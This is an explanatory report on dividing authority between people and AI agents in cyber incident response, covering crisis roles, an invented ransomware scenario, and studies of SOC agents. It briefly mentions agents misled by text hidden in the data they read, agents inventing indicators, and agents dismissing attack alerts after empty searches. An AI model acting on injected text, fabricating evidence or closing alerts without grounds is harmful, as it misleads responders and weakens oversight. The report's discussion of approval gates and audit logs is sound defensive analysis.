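# Where to draw the line between assistance and autonomy for AI agents in cyber incident response

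## Who decides what during a cyber incident

Incident response is the work an organisation does to find an attack on its computer systems, stop it, repair the damage and learn from it. People have always done most of that work, while software has supplied evidence and taken a few fixed actions by itself. Two newer kinds of AI, generative assistants and AI agents, now take part. A generative assistant answers questions, summarises and drafts text on request, while a person performs every action. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools. Some of those tools can cut a computer off the network or disable an employee's account. How much an agent may decide is a question of authority as well as technology, and organisations divided that authority among people, teams and outside firms well before agents arrived.

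### From the first alert to the review

The current US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2025 as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, replacing a 2012 edition. It distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable on a computing system, such as a login or a software update. An incident endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks or threatens to break security rules. Most events are harmless, so detection consists largely of filtering them out. Software reduces them to a number that people can review, and staff declare an incident when what remains meets criteria they wrote beforehand,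 with some allowance for known false alarms.

Responders then analyze the incident. They reconstruct the sequence of events, list the machines and accounts involved, and look for the root cause. They also have to estimate how far the attack has spread, which Nelson and colleagues count among the hardest parts of incident response. A superficial search can leave the attacker active on machines that nobody examined. Responders normally have to act on incomplete knowledge, and some questions are never answered. *Crisis of Cyber Origin* (2022), a crisis guide from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, advises making clear from the start that "patient 0", the first infected machine, may never be found.

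Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. Containment measures vary widely in how much they disrupt, from quarantining one file to blocking internet access for a whole company. Containment can also conflict with analysis. Some organisations delay it while they steer the attacker into a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues want the legal department to discuss this first, since an attacker may use the extra time to reach other systems.

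After containment, responders remove the attacker by deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts the attacker took over and closing the weaknesses that let the attacker in. During recovery, they restore systems, usually from backups, after checking those backups for signs of the same attack. A review follows, and ANSSI allows at most 30 days for it after the crisis ends.

In practice, the phases of incident response overlap. One team may be restoring the payroll system while another is still looking for the attacker. The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide showed the phases as a cycle, when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the 2025 edition calls for teams to apply lessons as soon as they learn them.

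### The SOC and the crisis cell

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks, investigates alerts and takes the first technical steps. *Anticiper les cyberattaques* (2024), a report from Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies, describes the SOC's traditional three levels. First-level analysts sort alerts and pass the serious ones up. Second-level analysts investigate those incidents, identify the affected systems and correct them. Third-level analysts look for intruders that no alert has revealed. The centre must run day and night, and false positives are a chronic problem.

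Many organisations hire an outside provider to respond to incidents. The contract then has to specify what the provider may do without asking, and Nelson and colleagues give the example of immediately switching off certain services to contain an incident. A company may therefore already have let an outsider interrupt its business under terms agreed in advance. That precedent is relevant to AI agents, although, unlike a contractor, an agent cannot be sued.

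The SOC resolves most alerts. When an attack halts activities or threatens heavy losses, the organisation convenes a crisis cell of managers and specialists to direct its response. ANSSI divides this cell into a strategic unit and an operational unit. The strategic unit has a crisis director, someone who keeps the log and passes information up and down the chain, and support staff who run the briefings and follow up on actions. It also includes representatives of the business departments, communication, human resources, finance, legal affairs, cybersecurity and IT. In the operational unit, a cyber or IT manager leads the experts who investigate, harden systems and rebuild them. The operational unit informs the strategic unit, which decides and gives direction. Cigref's earlier crisis report, *Réagir à une cyberattaque massive*, also separates an operational cell, drawn mostly from the IT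 department, from a decision-making cell that keeps the organisation running.

The strategic unit decides mostly non-technical questions, such as whether to stop the factory and what to tell customers, and when. It also coordinates reports to the authorities, which are legally required in some cases, and decides whether to call on the cyber insurance. Communication and legal staff approve the wording of public statements. ANSSI advises against paying a ransom because payment sustains the criminal trade and does not guarantee the return of the data. The guide does not specify who may overrule that advice, but probably only top management could, since a payment commits the company's money and exposes it legally.

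Containment involves both of the two levels, and ANSSI gives a usable rule for dividing the decisions. Technical teams can take precautionary measures on their own, but the strategic unit must validate any measure that affects business continuity, such as isolating systems, disconnecting servers or applications, or blocking internet access. Approval depends on the effect on the business, so taking a server offline with one click can need a director's approval even though a difficult forensic procedure may not. In NIST's looser guidance, Nelson and colleagues write only that leadership "may have" authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services, and they leave it to each organisation's policy to state which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment.

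Victims' accounts suggest how little time there is for procedure. Bouygues Construction, a French building group, told ANSSI that it decided to shut down its information systems worldwide when it lost central supervision of them. At the Nord-Ouest Hospital in Villefranche-sur-Saône, the on-call IT team raised the alarm, staff went to the data centre to switch everything off, and doctors went back to following up patients on paper. Both organisations accepted an enormous interruption on thin evidence. ANSSI selected these short testimonies for a guide, so they can't show how often a fast shutdown turns out to be a mistake. Its rules leave some room for acting this quickly, since the operational teams may mobilise without the strategic unit when an incident needs immediate action.

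### Where the evidence comes from, and what carries out the action

One of the three kinds of software that matter most is the log platform, which the industry calls SIEM (security information and event management). It gathers the records that computers and network devices keep of their own activity. Analysts search these records for anomalies and connect traces from different machines, such as a login on one and a strange file on another, both linked to the same account.

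Endpoint protection runs on individual workstations and servers. Its older form is antivirus software. The newer form, EDR (endpoint detection and response), works alongside antivirus, watches behaviour in real time and can act immediately against a threat. Analysts can also use its console to isolate a machine, which Cigref considers generally the best method. Cigref also advises disabling most administrator accounts early on, because attackers seek administrator access to control everything else. Staff disable these accounts in the directory, the system that manages identities and access rights.

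The third kind runs playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of response steps that people can also follow by hand. Playbook software, or SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), connects the other tools so that an alert in one can trigger a step in another, such as opening a ticket, looking up a machine's owner or isolating the machine. An AI agent in incident response generally works through these same tools, so what it can do depends heavily on the permissions people have given it.

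### Finding, recommendation, decision, execution

Four steps lie between an alert and a changed system, and arguments about AI in incident response often go wrong by running them together.

A finding is a claim about what is true, such as that a laptop is running ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Evidence can correct it. A recommendation proposes an action, such as isolating the laptop, and gives reasons for it, but nobody is obliged to follow it. A decision is a choice about whether to take the action, made by someone with the authority to do so. It commits the organisation, and a person is accountable for it. Execution is carrying out the action, in this case clicking the button in the console that disconnects the laptop from the network.

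Crisis organisation already assigns these steps to different people, roughly. Cigref has the operational cell analyse the technical situation and propose measures, which covers finding and recommendation. ANSSI's strategic unit decides, at least where the business is at stake, and the technical teams execute. But a role sheet from Campus Cyber, a French centre that brings cybersecurity organisations together, describes crisis teams that both recommend containment measures and carry them out. A finding that sounds certain can also settle the matter before anyone decides. A director who is told that "the server is being encrypted" has very little left to choose, so whoever produces the findings holds some of the power to decide, whatever their formal role, and so does an assistant that only writes summaries.

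### Automation before language models

Antivirus programs were already quarantining files in the 1990s, and nobody expected to approve each one. Nelson and colleagues suggest automatic containment measures such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised device to an isolated repair network, and halting an infected container (a packaged application that runs separately from others). They also suggest authorising internet providers to act automatically against large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails. They say only that organisations should *consider* automatic containment, but they fully recommend that staff be able to select and perform containment by hand, instead of the automatic measures or in addition to them.

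This older automation also caused harm. In April 2010, a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake a core Windows file for a virus, and large numbers of Windows XP machines restarted in a loop. Specialists would call this false containment, meaning containment applied to a system or account that was not under attack. Almost nobody objects to antivirus software, yet a rule that software should never act alone would prohibit it as well as AI agents.

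The four steps help show what has changed. When antivirus software quarantines a file, finding and execution happen within a fraction of a second, but the decision was made earlier, when someone wrote the rule "if a file matches this pattern, quarantine it" and someone at the company switched it on. Both could read the rule, test it and know in advance the kind of action it would produce. Even a bad playbook with thirty steps and a dozen branches takes only the actions its author wrote into it.

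An agent receives a goal, such as containing an intrusion, and chooses the steps itself. It decides which machine to examine, which account to suspect, and whether to isolate one workstation or a whole department. A person may have approved the goal and the list of tools, but nobody has approved the particular step or a rule that names it. Some decisions that a person would have made before the incident are now made by the software during it. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), which records a crisis exercise with more than 200 professionals, lists the growing autonomy of AI in critical areas as a risk to an organisation's resilience. This is a considered concern rather than a finding, because the exercise dealt with attacks on AI systems and did not test AI as a defender.

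### An invented case: Friday night at a manufacturer

The following company does not exist, and every figure and detail about it is invented.

A manufacturer has 800 workstations and one production-planning server. The server sends each assembly line its build instructions and parts lists. Without it, the plant can work from printed orders for about four hours before the lines stop. The next shift starts on Saturday at 06:00.

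On Friday at 23:40 the endpoint protection reports that a workstation in the purchasing department is encrypting its files. By 23:50 five more workstations are doing the same. The log platform shows that a single administrator account has logged in to all six. At 23:52 that account logs in to the production-planning server, where no file has changed so far. The login may be the attacker's next move, or it may be the server's nightly backup, which uses the same account and starts at about this time.

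One SOC analyst is on duty, and company policy lets her isolate workstations on her own authority. Disconnecting the server would interrupt production, and several factory systems depend on the administrator account, so only the crisis cell can decide to disconnect the server or disable the account. The crisis director is at home asleep, and in the last exercise the cell took 40 minutes to assemble by telephone.

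Each of the six workstations displays a ransom note in which the attackers demand payment within 72 hours and claim to have copied customers' technical drawings. Nobody has yet been able to confirm or rule this out. The last complete server backup is from Thursday night.

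## How a supervised agent differs from a generative assistant

A supervised agent is an AI agent that needs a person's approval before each action that changes a system or goes outside the team. It seems similar to a generative assistant, since in both cases a person stands between the software and the network. The differences are easier to see in a single alert, the first of the invented Friday night, when endpoint protection reports at 23:40 that a workstation in purchasing is encrypting its files. The times and findings that follow are also invented.

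### One alert, handled twice

With an assistant, the SOC analyst collects the evidence herself. She copies forty log lines from the endpoint console, pastes them into the assistant's window and asks what is happening. The assistant answers that a program in a temporary folder has renamed about 300 files in two minutes and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps on the disk, which fits ransomware. It suggests isolating the machine and finding out which account started the program. She isolates the workstation herself at 23:43, then asks the assistant to draft a message to the on-call IT manager. The draft mentions "infected machines in purchasing", but only one machine has raised an alert, so she corrects it before sending. She plans to look up the account next, but a phone call interrupts her.

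With a supervised agent, the alert itself starts the work. The SOC has given the agent a standing goal to establish whether such alerts are real and, if they are, to contain the affected workstation. The agent plans to identify the program, find out how it arrived and check whether other machines run it. The endpoint records show the renamed files, and the agent first suspects that an employee opened an infected attachment, but it finds no attachment in the mail records. The login records then show that the employee signed off at 17:30 and that an administrator account connected over the network at 23:36. The agent now suspects a stolen administrator account instead, and adds a search for that account on other machines to its plan.

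At 23:43 the agent requests permission to isolate the workstation, gives its reasons, explains how to undo the isolation, and waits. The analyst approves at 23:45. The agent sends the command, confirms in the console that the machine is isolated, and checks the log platform for any later connection from it. By then its other search has found the same account on a second workstation, so it files a second request.

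In these invented traces, the agent isolates the machine two minutes later than the analyst does with the assistant, but it follows up on the account without anyone having to remember to.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) includes a real trace of the investigative part of incident response. The test used logs from a recorded attack on a web server and a made-up alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". A language model received the alert and an overview of the logs. It chose up to four ready-made searches, could write one database query of its own, and picked keywords for a text search. Software ran the searches, and the model summarised the results in a second call. In a third call, the model received only the summary and either judged the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or sent it back for one more round. In one run, the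 system found 286 failed logins to a single account and recommended resetting its password.

Eilertsen and colleagues also gave four models the alert and the overview without the searches. None of the models judged the attack malicious, and most runs ended in "uncertain". With the searches, each model reached the correct verdict in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs. The test covered only one attack and one imagined alert, so it can't establish how reliable such a system is. The gap is large because the models without searches had almost no evidence. An assistant has much the same problem when an analyst pastes in too little information.

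### The parts behind the second trace

The language model inside an agent produces only text, so other software must act on that text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The scaffolding sends the model the goal, the findings so far and a list of tools. The model returns a request in a fixed format, which might name a search and the account to search for. The scaffolding checks the request, runs it, adds the result to the findings and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a conclusion or the agent reaches a step limit.

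Each tool is a function with defined inputs. The invented agent has four tools, which search the log platform, read endpoint records, search mail and isolate a workstation. Limits built into a tool apply regardless of what the model writes. Eilertsen and colleagues' software accepted only queries that read data, restricted them to a set time window and capped the number of rows returned.

Credentials are the accounts and keys the agent uses to sign in to those systems. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The paper recommends giving each agent its own identity with the fewest permissions its task needs, using short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, and barring agents from changing their own permissions. Letting an agent use the analyst's account would be convenient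 to set up, but the records would not show which of them had isolated a machine.

Memory is whatever the scaffolding stores and feeds back to the model. Without it, the agent would keep repeating its search of the mail records. Some agents also keep notes between incidents. A note that the nightly backup uses the administrator account would be very useful when that account logs in to the production-planning server at 23:52, but a false note would influence the agent just as much.

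The approval gate holds certain requests until a person answers. The Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If "ask before isolating" is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the safeguard works only as long as the model follows it. The model cannot skip the step if the isolation tool stays locked until the analyst's click releases a credential.

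The activity log records every search, result, request and approval. It can contain much of the same text as the memory, but the scaffolding may shorten the memory to save space, while the log must stay complete. Under the Australian guidance, agents therefore have no write access to logs.

### Assistant, agent and playbook

A fixed playbook belongs in the comparison too, since it also acts on systems.

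| | Fixed playbook | Generative assistant | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | Its author, before the incident | The analyst | The agent, though a person can refuse any change |
| What it can reach | The tools its author connected | The text the analyst supplies | Every system its credentials open |
| How an error spreads | The same wrong action repeats wherever the rule matches | Into the analyst's understanding, and further if she acts on it | Into the agent's next searches, then into the request for approval |
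| What a reviewer sees | The rule and its result | The answer, beside the logs she pasted | A request with selected evidence, and the full log if she opens it |

In the hypothetical overnight incident, a playbook with the rule "if a workstation is encrypting files, isolate it and open a ticket" would have cut off the first machine within seconds, well ahead of both the analyst and the agent. An agent adds very little to that step. It is more useful afterwards, when responders need to find out where the administrator account has been used, because a playbook includes that check only if its author thought of it.

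The price of this flexibility is a different kind of error. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, a survey by a Microsoft security researcher, describes how a wrong early hypothesis leads an agent to a poor query, whose result then reinforces the mistake. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, list this compounding among six basic ways in which agents fail. Another of the six is that tools amplify authority, so that a fault which would have produced a wrong sentence in an assistant produces a wrong action in an agent. An approval gate interrupts the second of these failures but does little about the first. If the invented agent had stayed with its attachment hypothesis, it would still have asked to isolate the right workstation, the analyst would have been right to approve, and the stolen account would have gone unnoticed. (Attackers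 can also mislead an agent deliberately, through text hidden in the data it reads.)

### Choosing the evidence

The line between advising and acting is less clear than it looks in the table, because an assistant's summary can determine what the analyst decides. If the forty pasted lines include the administrator's login at 23:36 and the summary leaves it out, the analyst responds as if only one computer were infected.

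An agent that can only read still influences an investigation, because it chooses what to read. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded company activity through a working log platform and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to five agent designs built on the same model, GPT-4.1. The agents could search but not change anything. They had to either pass each alert to an analyst or dismiss it, and in a SOC a dismissed alert may get no further review.

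Whether the agents dismissed an attack alert depended heavily on what their own searches returned. ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 30.3% of the attack alerts when at least one search returned a record and 98.6% when none did. For harmless alerts, whether the searches returned records barely changed the dismissal rate in any design. An empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing, which will happen if the agent mistypes a machine name or searches the wrong hour. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, although nobody checks dismissals.

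These figures are correlations, and some attacks may have left fewer traces to find. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and nearly all the attack alerts came from automated scanning of websites in a single scenario, so the percentages probably won't carry over to current models or to ransomware. The evidence is stronger that much of the difference between designs came from how each agent searched. All five designs used the same model and search tools, yet the best one caught about 60% of the 225 attack alerts, while the five together caught 199 (88%).

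Designers can work against this. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation system, built with the SOC of a large internet company, that widens its search conditions when events are missing from the chain it is following. Designers can also tie each claim to a source. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes Cognitive SOC, which turns raw alerts into a narrative and links its claims to public catalogues of attack techniques, detection rules and software flaws. It reached 99.6% linkage on 1,000 test alerts. Such links let a reviewer check what the narrative contains, but they can't reveal a login that no agent looked up.

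A playbook probably misses more evidence than an agent does, but its gaps stay the same, and anyone can find them by reading it beforehand. They might learn, for example, that it never searches the mail records. An agent's gaps depend on which searches it ran in that investigation, so the reviewer has to work out from the log which ones are missing. Restricting an agent to reading data prevents it from isolating the wrong machine, but because of these gaps it can still close an alert that should have led someone to isolate a compromised one.

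### From one model to several agents

Software agents existed before language models, and Xu and colleagues describe the earlier kind as dependent on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition. In their account, this began to change in 2020, as language models learned to handle new tasks from a few examples, then to draw on outside documents, and by 2023 to alternate between reasoning and calling tools.

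Vinay sorts the security systems of 2020 to 2025 into five generations. The first is a single model that works only on the text it receives and keeps no memory between questions, which is the simplest kind of generative assistant. The second can call tools, so when an analyst asks for events related to a suspicious address, the software writes and runs the search. A second-generation system can be either an assistant or an agent, because the same tool can serve a product that answers one question at a time or one that keeps working by itself.

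The third generation uses teams of agents, typically one that sorts alerts, one that investigates and one that checks the conclusions. The fourth standardises how agents call tools, for instance through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to other software. Because every call has a fixed form, software can check and record it and reject malformed commands, but a well-formed request can still name the wrong server. The fifth generation, the most advanced in the survey, takes a single order, such as "investigate this breach", and does everything from the first search to the final report, possibly including some containment. Vinay wants such systems to be read-only by default and to need manual approval for any change, which would make them supervised agents.

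The sequence does not show steady improvement. Vinay cites IRCopilot, a research prototype that divides incident response among several agents and reportedly completed up to 150% more tasks than a single model, but notes that no benchmark covers a SOC's work from alert to report. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the simplest design, limited to three tool calls, did better than the four more elaborate ones. One design that reviewed its own conclusions corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

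Tsegai and colleagues then got much better results with a more independent checker. They built a team of four agents, in which one proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, a third settles the dispute, and a fourth runs the searches. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on, and the agents share a record that they can add to but not overwrite. This team missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, against 40.4% for the best of the earlier designs, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The design was based on failures on the same 1,247 alerts used to test it, so the result probably overstates its performance somewhat. Still, the model was the same, and the improvement came from how the work was divided. According to Xu and colleagues, the drawback of such teams is that responsibility is spread across the agents, so it may not be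 possible to explain a bad outcome by any single agent's behaviour.

### What counts as an agent

Official bodies mostly define agents by their capacity to act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contrast generative AI, which creates content for people to use, with agentic AI, which can plan and act "without requiring human intervention". This definition must refer to what the system could do if no human approval were required. A strict reading would exclude supervised agents, yet the same guidance tells organisations to require human approval before high-impact actions.

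NIST limited its request for information to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, excluding chatbots not set up to act autonomously. That scope suits a study of security risks, but it would probably leave out the search-only agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, even though those agents' dismissals can determine whether anyone hears of an attack.

The broadest use of "agent" appears in CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l'heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note from a French advisory council. It defines an agent as a program that can make decisions or carry out actions using AI models, with or without human validation. But the lowest level on its scale of autonomy is software that follows fixed rules, with a car's cruise control as one example. By that standard, the manufacturer's playbook and 1990s antivirus software are both agents, even though neither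 chooses its own steps.

There is little evidence for commercial products. Vinay, who works for Microsoft, writes that Microsoft Security Copilot shows elements of the fifth generation, but gives the claim only one sentence and doesn't test it. The survey also criticizes some vendors for not describing how their systems are built. Researchers are no more consistent in how they use the term "agentic". Eilertsen and colleagues put it in their title but state that their system does not amount to proper AI agents, since it consists of three calls to one model in a fixed order. Another team could well have presented the same design as three cooperating agents.

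NIST has started an initiative on agent standards, but as of early 2026 it had not yet published its guidelines. Until such standards exist, a buyer learns less from a product's name than from asking whether the software can take a step that nobody specified in advance, and which credentials it holds when it does.

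## The case for leaving every consequential decision to people

One view of AI in incident response is that agents may gather evidence, analyse it and propose actions, while people make any decision that affects the business. An agent could still search every log in the company, prepare the command to disconnect a server, and draft a message to customers. People who hold this view need not object to antivirus software, since quarantining a file rarely stops production. They reserve for people the measures that must go to the strategic unit under ANSSI's rule. In the invented Friday-night incident, those measures are disconnecting the production-planning server and disabling the administrator account.

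Many security professionals hold this view. About twenty French security chiefs met on 24 June 2026 at the offices of Alliancy, a French magazine on digital business. According to *IA agentique*, the magazine's account of the evening, they agreed that AI makes their teams more productive but that autonomy is premature, especially in critical environments. Several were combining their own analysis tools and required a person to approve any sensitive action. The magazine ran the event with an IT integrator and doesn't name most of the speakers, so this is only the opinion of one group.

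Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions, and only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. One dissenting analyst thought delay riskier than a wrong classification, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. The interviewees were mostly Western European. They had also volunteered for a study about language models, so if anything they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that practitioners in earlier studies also consistently regarded AI as an aid to their work.

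People may want to keep a decision without being the best ones to make it, so the case for leaving consequential decisions to them rests on three arguments: responders know facts that aren't in any log, the decisions involve trade-offs between values, and someone must be accountable for them.

### What responders know that no log contains

A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft, and the model had no information about the company's routines. The 23:52 login at the invented manufacturer may likewise be only the nightly backup. Someone who knows how the backup works might be able to find out with one phone call.

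When analysts decide whether to act on an alert, they consider which assets the business depends on, who its users are, what regulators require and sometimes the political situation. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) calls much of this knowledge tacit, meaning that people have never put it into words. Researchers who took jobs in security operations centres to study them found a great deal of such knowledge, some of which the analysts had not recognised.

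But someone could write a backup schedule in a file and give it to the agent. About half of the practitioners in the interviews attributed the models' mistakes to missing context, and one blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Albanese and colleagues go further and propose treating the agent as an apprentice. It would work beside analysts, who would correct it and explain why, while a researcher in the SOC noted what the conversations left out. Developers would then use the analysts' feedback and the researcher's notes to improve the agent. If this works, the agent's ignorance is temporary, and arguments that depend on it will eventually stop applying. So far it is mostly a plan, since the prototype does not yet learn from corrections.

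A narrower version of the argument holds, because some facts that matter in a crisis are specific to that night. In the invented case, the plant manager may have promised a customer a delivery by Saturday noon, or that afternoon a technician may have moved the backup to Sunday and told only one colleague. An agent can't learn such things from past incidents. However, the analyst on duty probably doesn't know about the delivery either, and an outside provider's analyst would know even less. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to ask the plant manager, but a much weaker reason to prefer the analyst on duty to an agent.

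### Choices that evidence cannot settle

Suppose the agent proves that the 23:52 login is the attacker's. The company still has to decide whether to disconnect the server. If it does, the assembly lines will stop within hours. If it doesn't, it may lose the server altogether, and the attackers may copy more of the customers' drawings. Somebody has to weigh the company's production against its customers' secrets, and the near-certain loss of a shift against a smaller chance of a month's outage. More evidence would improve the estimates, but somebody would still have to judge how much a customer's secret is worth.

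One objection is that managers can weigh the trade-offs in advance. They could agree in January that protecting customers' drawings is worth one lost shift, and an agent could apply that decision in June. Military planners similarly issue operations orders, which set out an operation's objectives and limits before it starts.

In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen used Locked Shields 2025 to test five planning agents they had built. In that NATO exercise, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations defended a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure. Seventeen human teams had received the same scenario, rules and operations order. The simplest agent had only a short prompt. The fourth had a detailed prompt, a searchable document store and hand-picked background material, and the fifth added a war-gaming tool that looked for weaknesses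 in its plan. Each agent ran three times on each of three models, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept the best plan from each set of three, which left 15.

The agents' plans can be compared only loosely with those of the 17 human teams. The teams' plans were not available, so Sarjakivi and Moilanen reconstructed the main decisions from reports that most teams wrote afterwards. Three experts who had led national teams scored each agent's plan out of ten and judged whether it was executable and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable. They did not assess any human plan this way, so there are no human scores to compare with the agents' scores.

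The fourth agent, which ran on GPT-5, did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for executability. It got full marks for its priorities, while the other agents all invented some of the assets to be defended or left some out. The war-gaming tool made the results worse. The fifth agent, which was given the fourth agent's plan to improve, pursued technical details that it had partly made up and lost the complete list of assets. The agents were also poor at staffing, proposing teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. This may be less of a mistake than it seems, because the teams that did well in the exercise were 23% smaller than average.

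Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that agents can speed up planning significantly but are not ready to run defensive operations alone. The paper reports no planning times, so the claim about speed rests on the experts' opinion of the plans. The study used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably invent fewer assets. But the results may overstate how well agents would plan during a real attack, because the researchers picked the best of three runs. The runs varied a lot, and an organisation under attack may not have anyone free to compare three plans.

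The full marks for priorities only slightly weaken the argument about values. An operations order states the operation's purpose, so people had already done much of the weighing. The result suggests that an agent can apply priorities someone has written down. Most companies have written down very few, and managers who try will find that the right answer depends on things like how full the warehouse is that week. Still, the argument establishes only that people must set the values, not that they must do so during the incident.

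### How far advice alone can go

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) suggests that limiting agents to advice doesn't sacrifice most of their usefulness, at least for routine alerts. The rule would be hard to defend if it did. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about fourteen months and built an agent to help with that work. Given an alert, the agent checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, identifies the internal machine that contacted it and who uses that machine, then drafts a report. All its tools are read-only, so a failed run results in, to quote the paper, "a wasted investigation, not a change to the systems".

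The researchers based the design on what they saw during their shifts. Analysts spent most of their time copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction judging whether an alert was real. An agent that collects the evidence and leaves the judgement to them can therefore save a lot of time. Experienced analysts used the agent voluntarily for the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, but this estimate comes from comparing measured times with analysts' recollections of how long the manual work took. The reuse rate also measures only whether analysts accepted the output, not whether it was correct.

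The analysts seem to have been persuaded because they could easily check the agent's work. The agent presented evidence in the form they would have used themselves, and a later version added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Easy checking matters to the case for leaving decisions to people, because an analyst who has to redo the investigation before deciding gains nothing from the advice.

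An earlier trial by Albanese and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the university agent, shows why analysts need to check an agent's work. Their prototype processed ten real tickets, finding relevant threat intelligence in 80% of them and producing irrelevant or invented indicators in the rest. Sometimes it made up an internet address or a file fingerprint, looked it up and wrote an incorrect report from the result. The team could see this only because the software logged every lookup. Ten tickets are too few to estimate an error rate, and the model was small by current standards. But an invented address in a report wastes an analyst's time, and in an automatic blocking rule it could cut off a supplier.

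*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts asked for help with a command in 31% of the queries, usually to explain one they had found in the logs, and for help writing or improving text in 22%. Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves.

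The 4% is weak evidence for that conclusion. An analyst who asks "Is this malicious?" wants a finding rather than a choice of action, and Singh and colleagues did not count requests of that kind separately. The model also had no access to the company's systems, and analysts were forbidden to give it confidential data, so it lacked the information to judge most incidents. It was therefore sensible to ask it what a command does, whatever the analysts thought about who should make decisions. The sample is also narrow, since the participants were volunteers at one company and a single enthusiast wrote roughly 600 of the queries. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by the Australian science agency behind the research, announces a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts. The follow-up should help explain why analysts used the model as they did, but their use of a chatbot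 outside the network cannot show what they would delegate to an agent inside it.

For the manufacturer, a read-only agent might find out within a minute whether the backup software started a job at 23:52. It could not shorten the 40 minutes that the crisis cell needs to assemble, and that delay can also do harm. None of these studies measured advice in that situation. A wrong decision there could stop a factory, which is more serious than a university analyst wrongly closing a ticket.

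### Who answers for the decision

One security chief in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The same person said that customers whose files criminals have encrypted "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability." An agent can't be dismissed, fined or shamed, and no explanation it gives a customer can commit the company. On this argument, nobody can be held to account for a decision that no person made, and people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for. Some interviewees had noticed that analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system.

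The European practitioners in the interviews disagreed about what the law requires, although many people assume it supports leaving every consequential decision to people. One analyst believed there were no regulations at all, and an engineer considered them "showstoppers", especially for automation, but the legal texts support neither view.

Three sets of rules matter most once an attack is under way. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which member states write into national law. DORA is the EU regulation on the digital resilience of the financial sector. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted disclosure rules for listed companies in 2023.

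| | NIS2 | DORA | SEC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including some manufacturers | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Companies that report to the SEC |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within four business days of determining that an incident is material |
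| Later reports | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that notification | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later | An amended filing when missing information becomes available |
| Who answers | Management, which must approve and oversee security measures and can be liable for breaches | Management, which bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk | The company, in whose name an authorised person signs |

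All of these are duties to report and govern, and none of the three requires a person to approve isolating a computer. DORA even lists "automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" among the methods a financial firm may use. An agent could also draft the reports, provided the company takes responsibility for them.

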